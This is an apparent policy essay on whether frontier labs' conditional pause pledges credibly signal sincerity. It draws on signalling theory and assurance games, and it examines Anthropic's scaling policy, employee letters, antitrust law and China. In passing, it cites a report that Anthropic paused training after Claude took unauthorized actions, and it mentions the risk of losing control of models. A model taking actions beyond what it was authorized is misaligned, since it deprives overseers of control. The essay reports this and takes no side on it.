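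This works only because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would respond to the wage offer in the same way. Even when the costs differ, the signal can be uninformative. Everyone may get the education because employers think badly of people without it, or nobody may get it, in which case employers never see evidence that would correct their beliefs about people who have it.

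A halt would cost a sincere lab and a racing lab roughly the same revenue, so a pledge can distinguish them only if they differ in how much they want to continue after a model fails the danger test. A racing lab badly wants to continue, while a sincere lab might have stopped anyway, but only if it thinks stopping alone does some good. A sincere lab that accepts the coordination defence expects a lone halt to pass the lead to someone worse. It weighs that harm in addition to the lost revenue, while a racing lab doesn't care about it. The sincere lab could then have more reason than the racing lab to refuse the pledge, but the critics' inference requires it to have less.

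Spence adds that the signal must come in a suitable size. If students could buy only one or three units of education, one would be too little to distinguish anybody and three would be too much even for good applicants. Pause pledges have had a similar problem. A pledge that the lab can rewrite commits it to too little to show sincerity, and one that might mean halting for years, as Karnofsky read the old policy, may demand more than most sincere labs would accept. A promise to wait three months after a specified finding might be more informative than either.

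### Paying now and paying later

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by arranging to face consequences later if they back down, typically anger at home. They sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he admits that the reasoning behind this result doesn't always hold in practice.

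A pause pledge commits a lab to future action but requires no sacrifice on the day the lab makes it, so its value as evidence of sincerity depends on what happens to a lab that backs down. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how developers can show good intentions, suggests asking how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing the thing it stands for. A lab that doesn't intend to pause can easily make the pledge and appear sincere until a model fails the test that would trigger the pause.

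A delay is harder to fake than a promise because a lab can't recover the lost weeks, whatever it does next. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports one such delay. But this delay was short and investors bid up the shares, so a lab intent on racing could have accepted it too.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds of cost:

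- Installment costs fall due in the future whether or not anyone challenges the promise, like the upkeep of a foreign military base.
- Reducible costs are ones that the signaller pays at once but can recover by keeping its word.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four kinds to AI. It treats continuing verification of AI systems as an installment cost, and hosting embedded evaluators for years would presumably count as one too. In Quek's experiments on international politics, costs generally made a signal more credible only when they were high, but reducible costs did so even when they were low.

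In practice, signals often serve more than one purpose. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money but also improves the chance of winning a war, and shows that this second effect makes bluffing possible. Some safety work is similar. Better security protects dangerous model weights from theft, but the weights are also Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company that cared only about money would still pay to protect them.

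Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two problems that also apply to labs. First, the stakes grow, so a penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial compared with what an actor could later gain by breaking its promise. An actor with bad intentions can feign restraint and renege later. Second, aims change, because new people take over and power may corrupt those who stay. A pause pledge is very vulnerable to both problems, because the lab would have to honor it when it has its most valuable model yet, perhaps years after the people who wrote the pledge have left.

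### A worked example

Suppose an observer initially thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or racing. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them.

| Situation | Sincere labs that pledge | Racing labs that pledge | Chance of sincerity after a refusal | Chance of sincerity after a pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pledges are cheap to revise | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
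| (b) Breaking a pledge is ruinous | 60% | 5% | 30% | 92% |
| (c) As in (b), but most sincere labs accept the coordination defence | 10% | 5% | 49% | 67% |

If there were 100 sincere labs and 100 racing labs, 40 sincere and 95 racing labs would refuse in situation (b), so 40 of the 135 refusals, or 30%, would come from sincere labs. In situation (c), 90 sincere and 95 racing labs would refuse, so 90 of the 185 refusals, or 49%, would come from sincere labs.

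How much a refusal reveals about sincerity therefore depends on how often sincere labs would refuse. The pledge in (c) is as binding as the one in (b), but the observer learns almost nothing from a refusal. Even if no racing lab ever pledged, a refusal in (c) would lower the chance of sincerity only to 47%. An observer who started out suspicious, giving the lab a 20% chance of being sincere, would still give it 19% after the refusal, so nearly all of the suspicion would predate the refusal.

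In 2023 the labs were probably close to situation (a). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months, and all three companies later added exceptions that depend on what rivals do. Situation (c) looks closer now, because people with no lab to defend also reject a pledge made by one lab alone. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling, but calls its old policy unworkable. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher known as davidad, who approved of the rewritten policy. Davidad argued that voluntary slowdowns could no longer grow into an agreement among many countries, and that racing now gave most people alive the best chance of a good outcome.

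Money may bias a lab towards the coordination defence. But people who talk themselves into a convenient belief still hold it, so they may be seriously wrong about strategy without lying about what they want.

A better test would be a pledge that a lab can't use the coordination defence to refuse. Anthropic makes one in its current policy. It says it will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Refusing this pledge would have looked much worse than refusing an unconditional one, and Anthropic deserves some credit for making it. But Anthropic judges for itself whether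 it is far enough ahead, and with rivals this close the promise may never apply.

### What could make a pledge expensive to break

In his November essay, Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Outsiders can't observe willingness. If developers were required to hold models back, a pledge would be better evidence that they were willing to, but outsiders would need that evidence less because developers would have to do it anyway.

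Anthropic's policy currently sets few requirements for amending it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. It revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. A stronger commitment would need to be one that directors could lawfully accept and that the lab couldn't remove just by amending its own policy.

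Anthropic's board could legally defend a halt, and probably also a promise to halt. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Courts are unlikely to overturn an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. The same freedom would let the board defend carrying on. Google DeepMind would find a halt or a pledge harder to defend, because its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary company.

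A lab could sign a contract with an investor or a cloud supplier that promises a halt and gives that party the right to sue. But investors and suppliers profit when the lab keeps training, and they could agree to cancel the promise. A nonprofit would be less likely to cancel it, but would have difficulty enforcing it in court. Judges are reluctant to enforce penalties far above the actual loss, and it is hard to say what a nonprofit loses when somebody trains a model.

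A company's charter, its founding legal document, is much harder to change than a policy because shareholders as well as directors have to approve the change, and the charter can require a large majority. (OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a statement of principles, not a document of this kind.) Delaware law also lets a charter limit what a board may do, which makes it easier for directors to accept such a restriction. But the shareholders voting on whether to remove a pause clause would stand to gain from removing it. Anthropic also reworded its automated-research threshold twice within five months, and a charter would have made it much harder to change a definition that the company soon found faulty.

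A lab could put money in escrow with an independent trustee, who would return it if the lab halted as promised and give it away if the lab didn't. This is a reducible cost, the kind that worked in Quek's experiments even when it was low. Directors could approve a modest deposit without much legal risk, and the lab couldn't change the terms by itself. But the stakes grow, and a company that would lose $50 billion by halting would rather forfeit a $5 billion deposit. Depositing shares instead of cash would help, because their value would rise with that of the lab's models, but directors would struggle to justify a deposit large enough to deter the lab from breaking its promise.

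California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Directors can readily accept this, since they have to obey the law anyway. But California lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons, and caps the fine at $1 million per violation. A lab can therefore avoid breaking the law by withdrawing a promise just before acting against it. Legislators could close this gap by keeping the old version in force for, say, a year after any loosening. A lab could also adopt such a notice period voluntarily. The coordination defence gives it some reason to refuse, since a rival might get ahead during that year, but less reason than for refusing an open-ended pledge.

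Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an act that removes or nearly removes an option, rather than attaching a penalty to it. Giving an outsider control over a lab's training runs would be an example. Anthropic has no such arrangement. The closest thing is a rule that the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision to go ahead that relies partly on the risk rivals already create, which may amount to a veto in that one situation. Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't see why he should give the Trust much weight, given its members and the company's behavior. Embedded evaluators can report what they find but can't stop a run. Directors would probably need charter authority to hand over such a central power. They would also want a way to remove an outsider who misused it, but they could use the same procedure to remove one who used it well.

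### Withdrawing a promise and never making one

A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's post on the February rewrite was distressed that people worried about AI were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought had laughed at the idea of safety. The complaint may be justified with respect to sincerity.

In situation (a), a lab that refuses to pledge has a 40% chance of being sincere. Suppose that half of the sincere labs that pledged later withdraw, along with 90% of the racing ones. Then 30 sincere labs and 36 racing labs withdraw, so a lab that withdrew has a 45% chance of being sincere, slightly higher than one that refused to pledge. But if only a third of the sincere labs withdraw and all of the racing ones do, the chance falls to 33%. These figures are also illustrative, but they show that withdrawing a pledge can be better or worse evidence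 of sincerity than refusing one, depending on how many sincere labs would have kept their pledges when the politics turned against them.

Withdrawing a pledge is clearly worse for a lab's reliability than refusing to make one, because people may have acted on the promise. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalls that the RSP was already Anthropic's second reassurance, after one about not pushing the frontier. One reversal might be bad luck with the political climate, but after two it is reasonable to discount the company's next assurance, whatever it intends.

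The withdrawal also showed that a lab can break a pledge without suffering much for it. Anthropic received a lot of criticism but apparently faced few other consequences, and Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that companies will probably keep getting away with it. The work on states suggests why. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country. A lab's investors and customers likewise gain when it carries on, while the people who objected most had little power to punish it. Sincere labs will now find it harder to get outsiders to believe their promises, because outsiders have seen a prominent pledge broken with few consequences.

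### Whether candour is evidence of honesty

Anthropic at least announced the change before any model had triggered the pledge. A dishonest lab could have kept the pledge, taken credit for it, and quietly lowered the threshold just before releasing a model that would have crossed it. A lab that meant to keep exploiting the pledge has more to lose by admitting that it no longer holds than a lab that didn't, so the admission is evidence of honesty.

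But it is limited evidence. The admission hurt Anthropic only because it had made the promise, and a lab that never pledged loses nothing by saying it isn't bound. Anthropic had also been less forthcoming about the escape clause in its October 2024 footnote. Even while defending the rewrite, Kaplan said the company was "committed to doing as well or better" than its competitors if they all transparently did the right thing on catastrophic risk. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had just shown it could back out of anything it called a commitment. Honesty about promises also reveals little about a lab's aims, because a lab can be truthful about intending to keep racing.

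Some of Anthropic's admissions are credible for a different reason. Zinner reports that the company had already warned, in an earlier version of its share prospectus, that it "may imminently meet" its automated-research threshold. Investors might sue a company that withheld this, so a merely prudent company would have disclosed it, as would an honest one. The disclosure is therefore poor evidence of Anthropic's character, but outsiders can believe it without trusting the company.

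## Whether labs are waiting for assurance or for an excuse

Labs that refuse to pause alone usually say they would pause if their rivals did. Some may mean it, while others might keep training after everyone else had stopped, and both would give the same reason for not stopping today. Game theory distinguishes between these two positions, and the difference suggests what to look for in the labs' promises.

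### Two games that look alike from outside

The economist Amartya Sen drew the distinction in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper on saving for future generations. Suppose everyone would like everyone to save more. In what Sen called the isolation paradox, a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each person does best by not saving, whatever the others do, so people have to be forced to save to get the result they all want. In the assurance problem, each person is glad to save as long as the others do, so they need confidence in one another but don't have to be forced.

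In this example, two labs each have a model that may be dangerous. The numbers below are illustrative, and a higher number means the lab prefers that outcome more.

| What happens | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs pause | 4 | 4 |
| Both labs race | 2 | 2 |
| The lab pauses alone | 0 | 0 |
| The lab races alone | 3 | 5 |

Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. A lab that pauses can expect a payoff of 4p. In the assurance game, a lab that races can expect 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so it should pause only if p is at least two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that races can expect 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always more than 4p, even if the rival is certain to pause.

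A lab in an assurance game that thinks its rival is 60% likely to pause will therefore race, and to an outsider it will look the same as a lab that would race regardless. Labs often point out that stopping alone is the worst outcome, but this is true in both games. The games differ in what a lab would do if it were sure that the others had stopped.

That depends on how much the lab would gain by racing alone. If racing alone is worth T, the lab needs p to be at least 2/(6 − T). When T is 3.5, p must be at least 80%, and when T is above 4, no probability is high enough. A lab will estimate T as low if it expects a lone racer to cause a catastrophe, and high if it thinks the warnings are overblown. T will probably also grow as models become more valuable, so a lab could move from an assurance game to a prisoner's dilemma while its public statements stay the same.

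The more rivals a lab has, the more confident it must be that each one will pause. If five rivals decide independently, each must be about 92% likely to pause for there to be a two-thirds chance that all of them do. Much of this difficulty comes from assuming independence, and labs watch one another closely. An agreement that takes effect only when the last company signs would remove the risk of being the only one to pause at the start, though a company might still cheat later.

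The value of zero for pausing alone is also an assumption, and the coordination defence depends heavily on it. If pausing alone were worth 1, the lab would need only a 50% chance that its rival would join in. If it were worth 2, the lab could pause without waiting for anybody. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay, so a lone delay of six weeks evidently isn't ruinous, though a halt of two years might be. A lab therefore has a weaker case for waiting for its rivals when the proposed pause is shorter.

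### What each kind of lab would pay for

A lab in a prisoner's dilemma may sincerely want coordination, since it would rather every lab paused than every lab raced. But it would most like the others to stop while it continues. It benefits just from calling for a pause, because it gets ahead if a rival slows down in response, and it loses nothing and looks responsible if nobody listens.

A lab in an assurance game has reason to do more than ask its rivals for assurance. Their doubts that it would pause help keep everyone racing, so it should want to make a credible promise to pause if they do, and to fund ways to verify that promise.

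Accepting inspection is better evidence than making an appeal, but its strength as evidence depends on what the inspectors can do. If labs that cheat face a heavy penalty, both kinds of lab should welcome inspection, because it raises their payoff from 2 to 4. If inspectors can only report what they see, a lab in an assurance game still benefits, because rivals who can see it pausing are more likely to pause. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma has no such reason to let inspectors in, since it would race even if it knew its rival had stopped. A lab therefore gives the strongest evidence by offering to accept inspection before any penalty exists.

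Anthropic's embedded evaluators roughly fit this description, since the company invited them without waiting for its rivals. But inspectors can't catch a lab breaking a promise to pause if the lab never made one. Until Anthropic says when and by how much it would slow down, a lab with worse intentions could host the same evaluators at little risk.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied this sort of reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They listed five things that make cooperation likelier:

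- more trust that the others will cooperate
- a larger gain when everyone cooperates
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone
- a smaller gain from exploiting those who cooperate
- a larger loss when nobody does

Trust corresponds to p, and the rest correspond to the four rows of the table. Their more useful point is that companies can change these numbers, for instance by working together on safety research or opening their development to outside oversight. If a lab says it is waiting for its rivals but does nothing to make their cooperation more likely, it probably doesn't want that cooperation very much.

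A lab can also have the preferences of an assurance game for selfish reasons. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and a leader might like a shared pause because it preserves the lead. Critics of Anthropic's motives should care about this, but its rivals needn't care as much, because a lab that benefits from a shared pause has a good reason to keep to it.

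### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes three commitments about how the company will respond to its competitors. Each has its own trigger, and none has changed since Anthropic introduced them in February.

**Anthropic in the lead.** This is the promise to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold while no competitor is close behind.

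Anthropic's commitment for the case where competitors have strong safety measures comes closest to "we will if they will". It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near the same threshold can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, "as far as we can tell", and delay development and deployment until it does.

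Under "general upleveling," if even one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic "will not necessarily delay" anything in the meantime.

The trigger that is easiest to meet therefore comes with the weakest promise. The commitment about careful competitors is stronger, but it concerns safeguards, so rivals who simply stopped training before they reached the threshold would not trigger it. They might trigger the commitment about being in the lead, since Anthropic would then have clear evidence that nobody else was about to reach the threshold. Together, the two commitments oblige Anthropic to hold back if all its rivals hold back early enough.

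But one careless competitor near the threshold would cancel both commitments, because Anthropic would no longer have a clear lead and its competitors would not all be careful. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of satisfying Anthropic, the chance that all five would is about 33%. The labs say they face a mix of careful and careless rivals. This is the situation that worries them most, and the policy's commitments are weakest there.

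The appendix does not say who decides whether a trigger has occurred. The decision would presumably fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers assess only procedure, not substance. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these scenarios applies. A rival that wanted to trigger the promise could not tell from the text what it would have to show or to whom.

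The appendix probably requires very little at the moment beyond copying affordable improvements. The conditions about Anthropic's own models may already hold, given its November announcement about the automated-research threshold, but the conditions about its rivals almost certainly don't. OpenAI is too close for Anthropic to have clear evidence of a lasting lead, and the alignment warning from OpenAI's chief scientist makes it hard to believe that every competitor has its risks contained.

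Karnofsky regards the appendix as an attempt to signal intentions and expects its benefits and drawbacks to be small. He thinks solving the coordination problem would take a different sort of mechanism. He also says that if Anthropic gained strong assurance against catastrophic misalignment, he would expect it to say so publicly and to offer privately any evidence it couldn't publish. That would help rivals act on similar promises, but only after Anthropic had gained that assurance itself.

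He argues that the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind would treat a halt as an opportunity. This is an odd reason, since every player in a prisoner's dilemma does that. He may mean that some companies see so little danger that they would rather race than join even a verified pause. If so, assurance that their rivals had stopped would not persuade them to pause, and somebody would have to compel them.

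That would be a good reason not to promise a pause that depends on every company, but a weaker reason not to promise one that depends on a few. Anthropic could, for example, promise to pause if OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did. It would still have to judge whether the other companies were far enough behind to ignore, but the least responsible of them could no longer automatically cancel the promise by refusing to pause.

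### What the employees asked for

In "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement, lab employees asked the US government to support work on tools for a future slowdown. They argued that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

The statement contains no promises. It specifies no capability at which companies should slow down, no date by which the tools should be ready, and no inspection that the signatories' employers would accept. This is understandable because employees can't commit their companies, but the companies added no promises when they endorsed it. OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording,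 so at least one company had a chance to ask for something firmer.

The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, without saying that anyone should use it yet. Some readers thought they had asked for more. Deseret News (2026), for example, described the statement as a simple request to slow development until people can be sure of controlling the models.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the day of publication, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By August there were 1,376, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's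 employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He also notes that Musk's company was conspicuously absent.

Such a list has some value in an assurance game. If doubts about rivals are holding a lab back, learning that a rival's chief scientist also wants a way to slow down should encourage it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, saw this shared awareness as the statement's main value.

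But the signatories agreed on less than their number suggests. Schulman would prefer that the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, and signed because a planned response would be better than a panicked one. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that readers can take "address emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, when some signatories mean human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was right because it won more signatures. The ambiguity also makes the signatures less reassuring, since someone who would slow down to fix a security problem may not be willing to stop for years.

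On 3 September, five state legislators asked the labs for something much closer to a real conditional promise. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the labs to immediately set up a pacing framework that they would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The legislators wanted this in addition to legislation because they doubted that governments could move fast enough. Nine days later Amodei proposed something similar, but did not commit Anthropic to it.

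The labs had an unusually good opportunity to go further at the end of that month, when the president brought their leaders together. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the result as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could help the six companies trust one another later, but none of the accord's measures limits how fast a company trains.

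### Checking on a rival

A lab can't easily see what its rivals are training. The AI Futures Project, whose August proposals include several ways to slow American labs, would have auditors check how companies use their computing power. The simplest rule would require companies to use all of it to serve customers for a while. Any training would then be a breach, so auditors would not have to decide what it was for.

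A looser rule would reserve perhaps 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Research described as safety work can also make models more capable, so the group would require companies to publish the code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check only that companies had published them, and a company that used the safety share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors.

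Another rule would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. Auditors would need access inside the company to know which models its researchers were using, but they would not have to measure how dangerous any model was.

The group believes that the US government could impose pacing on American companies with essentially no further preparation. If that is right, domestic verification is less of an obstacle than comparisons with nuclear arms control suggest. But the group worked out these tentative proposals in about a week, and they rely on legal compulsion. In a voluntary scheme, auditors would see only what each company chose to show them, and hidden training in another country would remain hard to detect.

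Any scheme also needs somebody to go first. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and that a developer whose model fails should pause certain research and development. The other developers would then pause too, and everyone would investigate the problem before resuming. One developer would therefore pause alone at first, if only briefly and with good reason to expect the others to follow, so a lab that would never move first could not take part even in this plan.

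### Antitrust law

*Coordinated Pausing* singles out antitrust law as an obstacle, and the problem is real. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back new products could easily look like one. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Even a public offer to pause if others do carries some risk, since the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as unlawful.

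Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. This legal difficulty partly excuses the vagueness of the labs' offers and gives them a reason, other than shifting responsibility, to ask the government for help. The government can authorise coordination that companies can't safely agree on by themselves. During the pandemic, for instance, it used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate with some protection from antitrust claims.

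But antitrust law still leaves a lab several options. It can decide on its own to slow down, host evaluators or say publicly what finding would make it stop. It can usually join its rivals in petitioning for a law. It can also ask the Justice Department, which has a procedure for such requests, whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. A lab in an assurance game has good reason to ask, because a favorable answer would remove one of the main obstacles to the outcome it says it wants.

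### China

If every developer has to join, Chinese labs make a complete pause less likely. Suppose all the American labs were certain to pause, but a Chinese competitor were only 10% likely to. The chance of a complete pause would be 10%, far below the two thirds that the assurance game requires. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear losing the lead to China, where models that anyone can download are catching up.

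But the labs need China to join a pause only if it could overtake them before the pause ended. A pause shorter than China's lag would shrink the American labs' lead but not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which train on the outputs of American models and might steal their weights and algorithms. By that reasoning, competition from China is a good argument against a long pause that excludes it, but a much weaker one against a pause of a few months among American companies.

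Amodei seems to accept part of this. According to Mowshowitz, the November essay argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If so, Anthropic could say how long a pause it would join without China, and which American companies would have to take part. The framework on pace it plans to produce in January would be a natural place for this.

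## What would happen if one lab stopped

No frontier lab has stopped for long (the delays of 2026 lasted weeks), so no past case shows whether a lone halt works. The coordination defence therefore rests on a forecast, which depends on what the lab stops and for how long. In this section, a halt means that the lab stops training more capable models but keeps selling the ones it has.

### Customers, staff and money

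A lab that stopped training would keep its revenue at first, then lose customers as rivals released better models. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic, after their partial pauses last summer, as competing to look the most careful without slowing so much that customers switched to a more capable product. That suggests the labs have some room to slow down, though perhaps not much.

Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, according to ABC News. That gives the company enough cash to survive some months without a new model. But it announced its delay eleven days after the sale, so nobody knows whether investors would have paid less had they heard about it first. Its shares rose afterwards, which suggests they would not have paid much less.

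Karnofsky expects a lone pause to help rivals recruit. Amodei's stories about recruits who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices suggest that a pause would also attract some people to the lab. Both are probably right, but about different people. Researchers who want to train the largest models would be the most likely to leave, and they are the ones whose departure would speed up a rival and make it harder for the lab to restart.

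One advocate of a lone pause thinks it might be good for business, because Anthropic seemed to gain from refusing the Pentagon's demands. A commenter replied that it is much harder to argue this about stopping all work on better models. This seems right, since the Pentagon dispute didn't make Claude any worse than its competitors. Customer spending and staff departures would eventually show how large these losses are, but a six-week delay is too short to reveal much.

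### One developer fewer at the frontier

If a lab stops, one fewer company is advancing the frontier. Under the coordination defence, this is almost worthless, yet Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If a leader speeds up its rivals, its absence should slow them a little, at least until another company takes its place. Anthropic can't easily claim that its example strongly influences rivals' safety practices but has no effect on their speed.

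The size of the effect depends on what stops. Lifland reports modelling in which Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training, during which the rest of its research continued, pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research would do more if it stayed in force as progress accelerated. In the same modelling, it delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians with a lot of uncertainty around them, but they are a good reason to ask any lab that announces a pause what its researchers will do in the meantime.

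Labs further behind might slow down too, if they depend on the leader's models to improve their own. *America First*, a self-described speculative essay, proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from what American models can publicly do. A high figure would strengthen the case for slowing all the American labs without waiting for the rest of the world. It would be weaker support for halting only one, because foreign labs could copy another American model instead.

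### Safety research without the newest models

A lab that stopped would lose access to newer models of its own, but it would free staff for safety and security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that during a partial pause the company moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and put pre-training researchers to work on safeguards and security. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which reproduces the November announcement, says that Anthropic is again moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Not everyone who is good at training models will be good at alignment research, but security work can use strong engineers straight away.

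The longer-term problem is paying for the research. One LessWrong commenter expects that safety work at a halted Anthropic would basically collapse because the company could no longer afford the computing power. The person they were answering suspects that experiments on existing models cost far less than big training runs, and guesses that the money would last 6 to 12 months at most. The exchange took place in April, before the share sale, which makes a halt of several months look easier to afford, though not one of several years.

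*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety progress takes time at each stage of development, even if AI systems do most of the alignment work. If one lab stops alone, it gains that time for its own safety work. This helps with the models other labs are building only if those labs adopt what it learns. Outsiders could check this by tracking whether rivals use the methods it publishes.

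### The halt as an alarm

Two LessWrong essays from 2026 argue that the labs underrate how governments, rivals and the public would react.

The first, published on 1 April, is a news report about an imaginary pause. Anthropic stops training new models, keeps selling the old ones and gives no date for resuming. AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in value within two days. Senator Sanders's bill to stop data centre construction gains eight co-sponsors, and five governments call for emergency negotiations. Rivals praise or mock Anthropic, and carry on. The argument is that people can't easily dismiss a warning from a company that has given up hundreds of billions of dollars to deliver it. The author explained in the comments that the aim was to ask how the world would react to a pause, not to predict how Anthropic would conduct one.

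Commenters object that the two questions can't be separated. In the story, Anthropic says only that its safety techniques aren't yet adequate, and journalists wonder why it stopped. One commenter thinks any pause announcement that leaves people wondering why has already failed, and compares it to the OpenAI board's announcement in 2023 that it was removing Altman for not being "consistently candid". The board offered no proof and had to take him back within days.

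Another commenter, who doubted that China wants a treaty as much as it wants relief from American export controls, sketched a more competent halt:

1. The lab finds that its separate reasons for thinking a model safe have all failed at once.
2. It spends weeks trying to repair the model, while its lead shrinks.
3. Outside bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute examine the evidence, and the lab presents it to its rivals.
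4. Its chief executive then goes to Congress with a draft policy that would make every company pause.

The author found much of this compelling and conceded that the governments in the story reacted implausibly fast. The author put the chance of adequate laws below 50%, even if governments around the world made a serious effort to legislate.

The second essay, a reply to Anthropic's June post on recursive self-improvement, proposes that Anthropic stop capabilities work for three months, put everything into safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask the other labs to join. Its best evidence is the response to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had held back from general release and shared with selected companies. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute, which the author had thought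 necessary but unlikely. The author expects a pause would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and thinks three months is too short for Meta, Musk's company or the Chinese labs to catch up much.

One commenter replied that the worry about Mythos was specific, easy to understand and partly solvable, and that a pause over vaguer fears, followed by a restart with little to show for it, might not send the same signal. Another thought politicians would have dismissed Anthropic's restraint as arrogance or hype if banks with very large security budgets hadn't also told the US Treasury that the model was a big deal. A further objection was that a lab can surprise people this way only once, so it may do better to wait until more researchers at other companies are worried. The author answered that by the time anyone knows exactly how people will lose control of an AI, it will be too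 late.

Karnofsky replies that a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded. He was writing in February about the politics of the time, and events have since weakened his argument. The Hugging Face break-in gave people something concrete to fear, and the heads of three rival companies have said publicly that the field should slow down. People would now find it much harder to dismiss a halt as one company's eccentricity.

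Governments would not necessarily do what the company wanted. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, collects the first official American responses to Amodei's September essay. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the labs held accountable, but stressed staying ahead of China. The White House later supported outside evaluators, so the appeal may have helped bring about some oversight, but it led to no limit on the speed of development. The 2023 call for a six-month pause had even less effect. According to Lawfare, it attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused.

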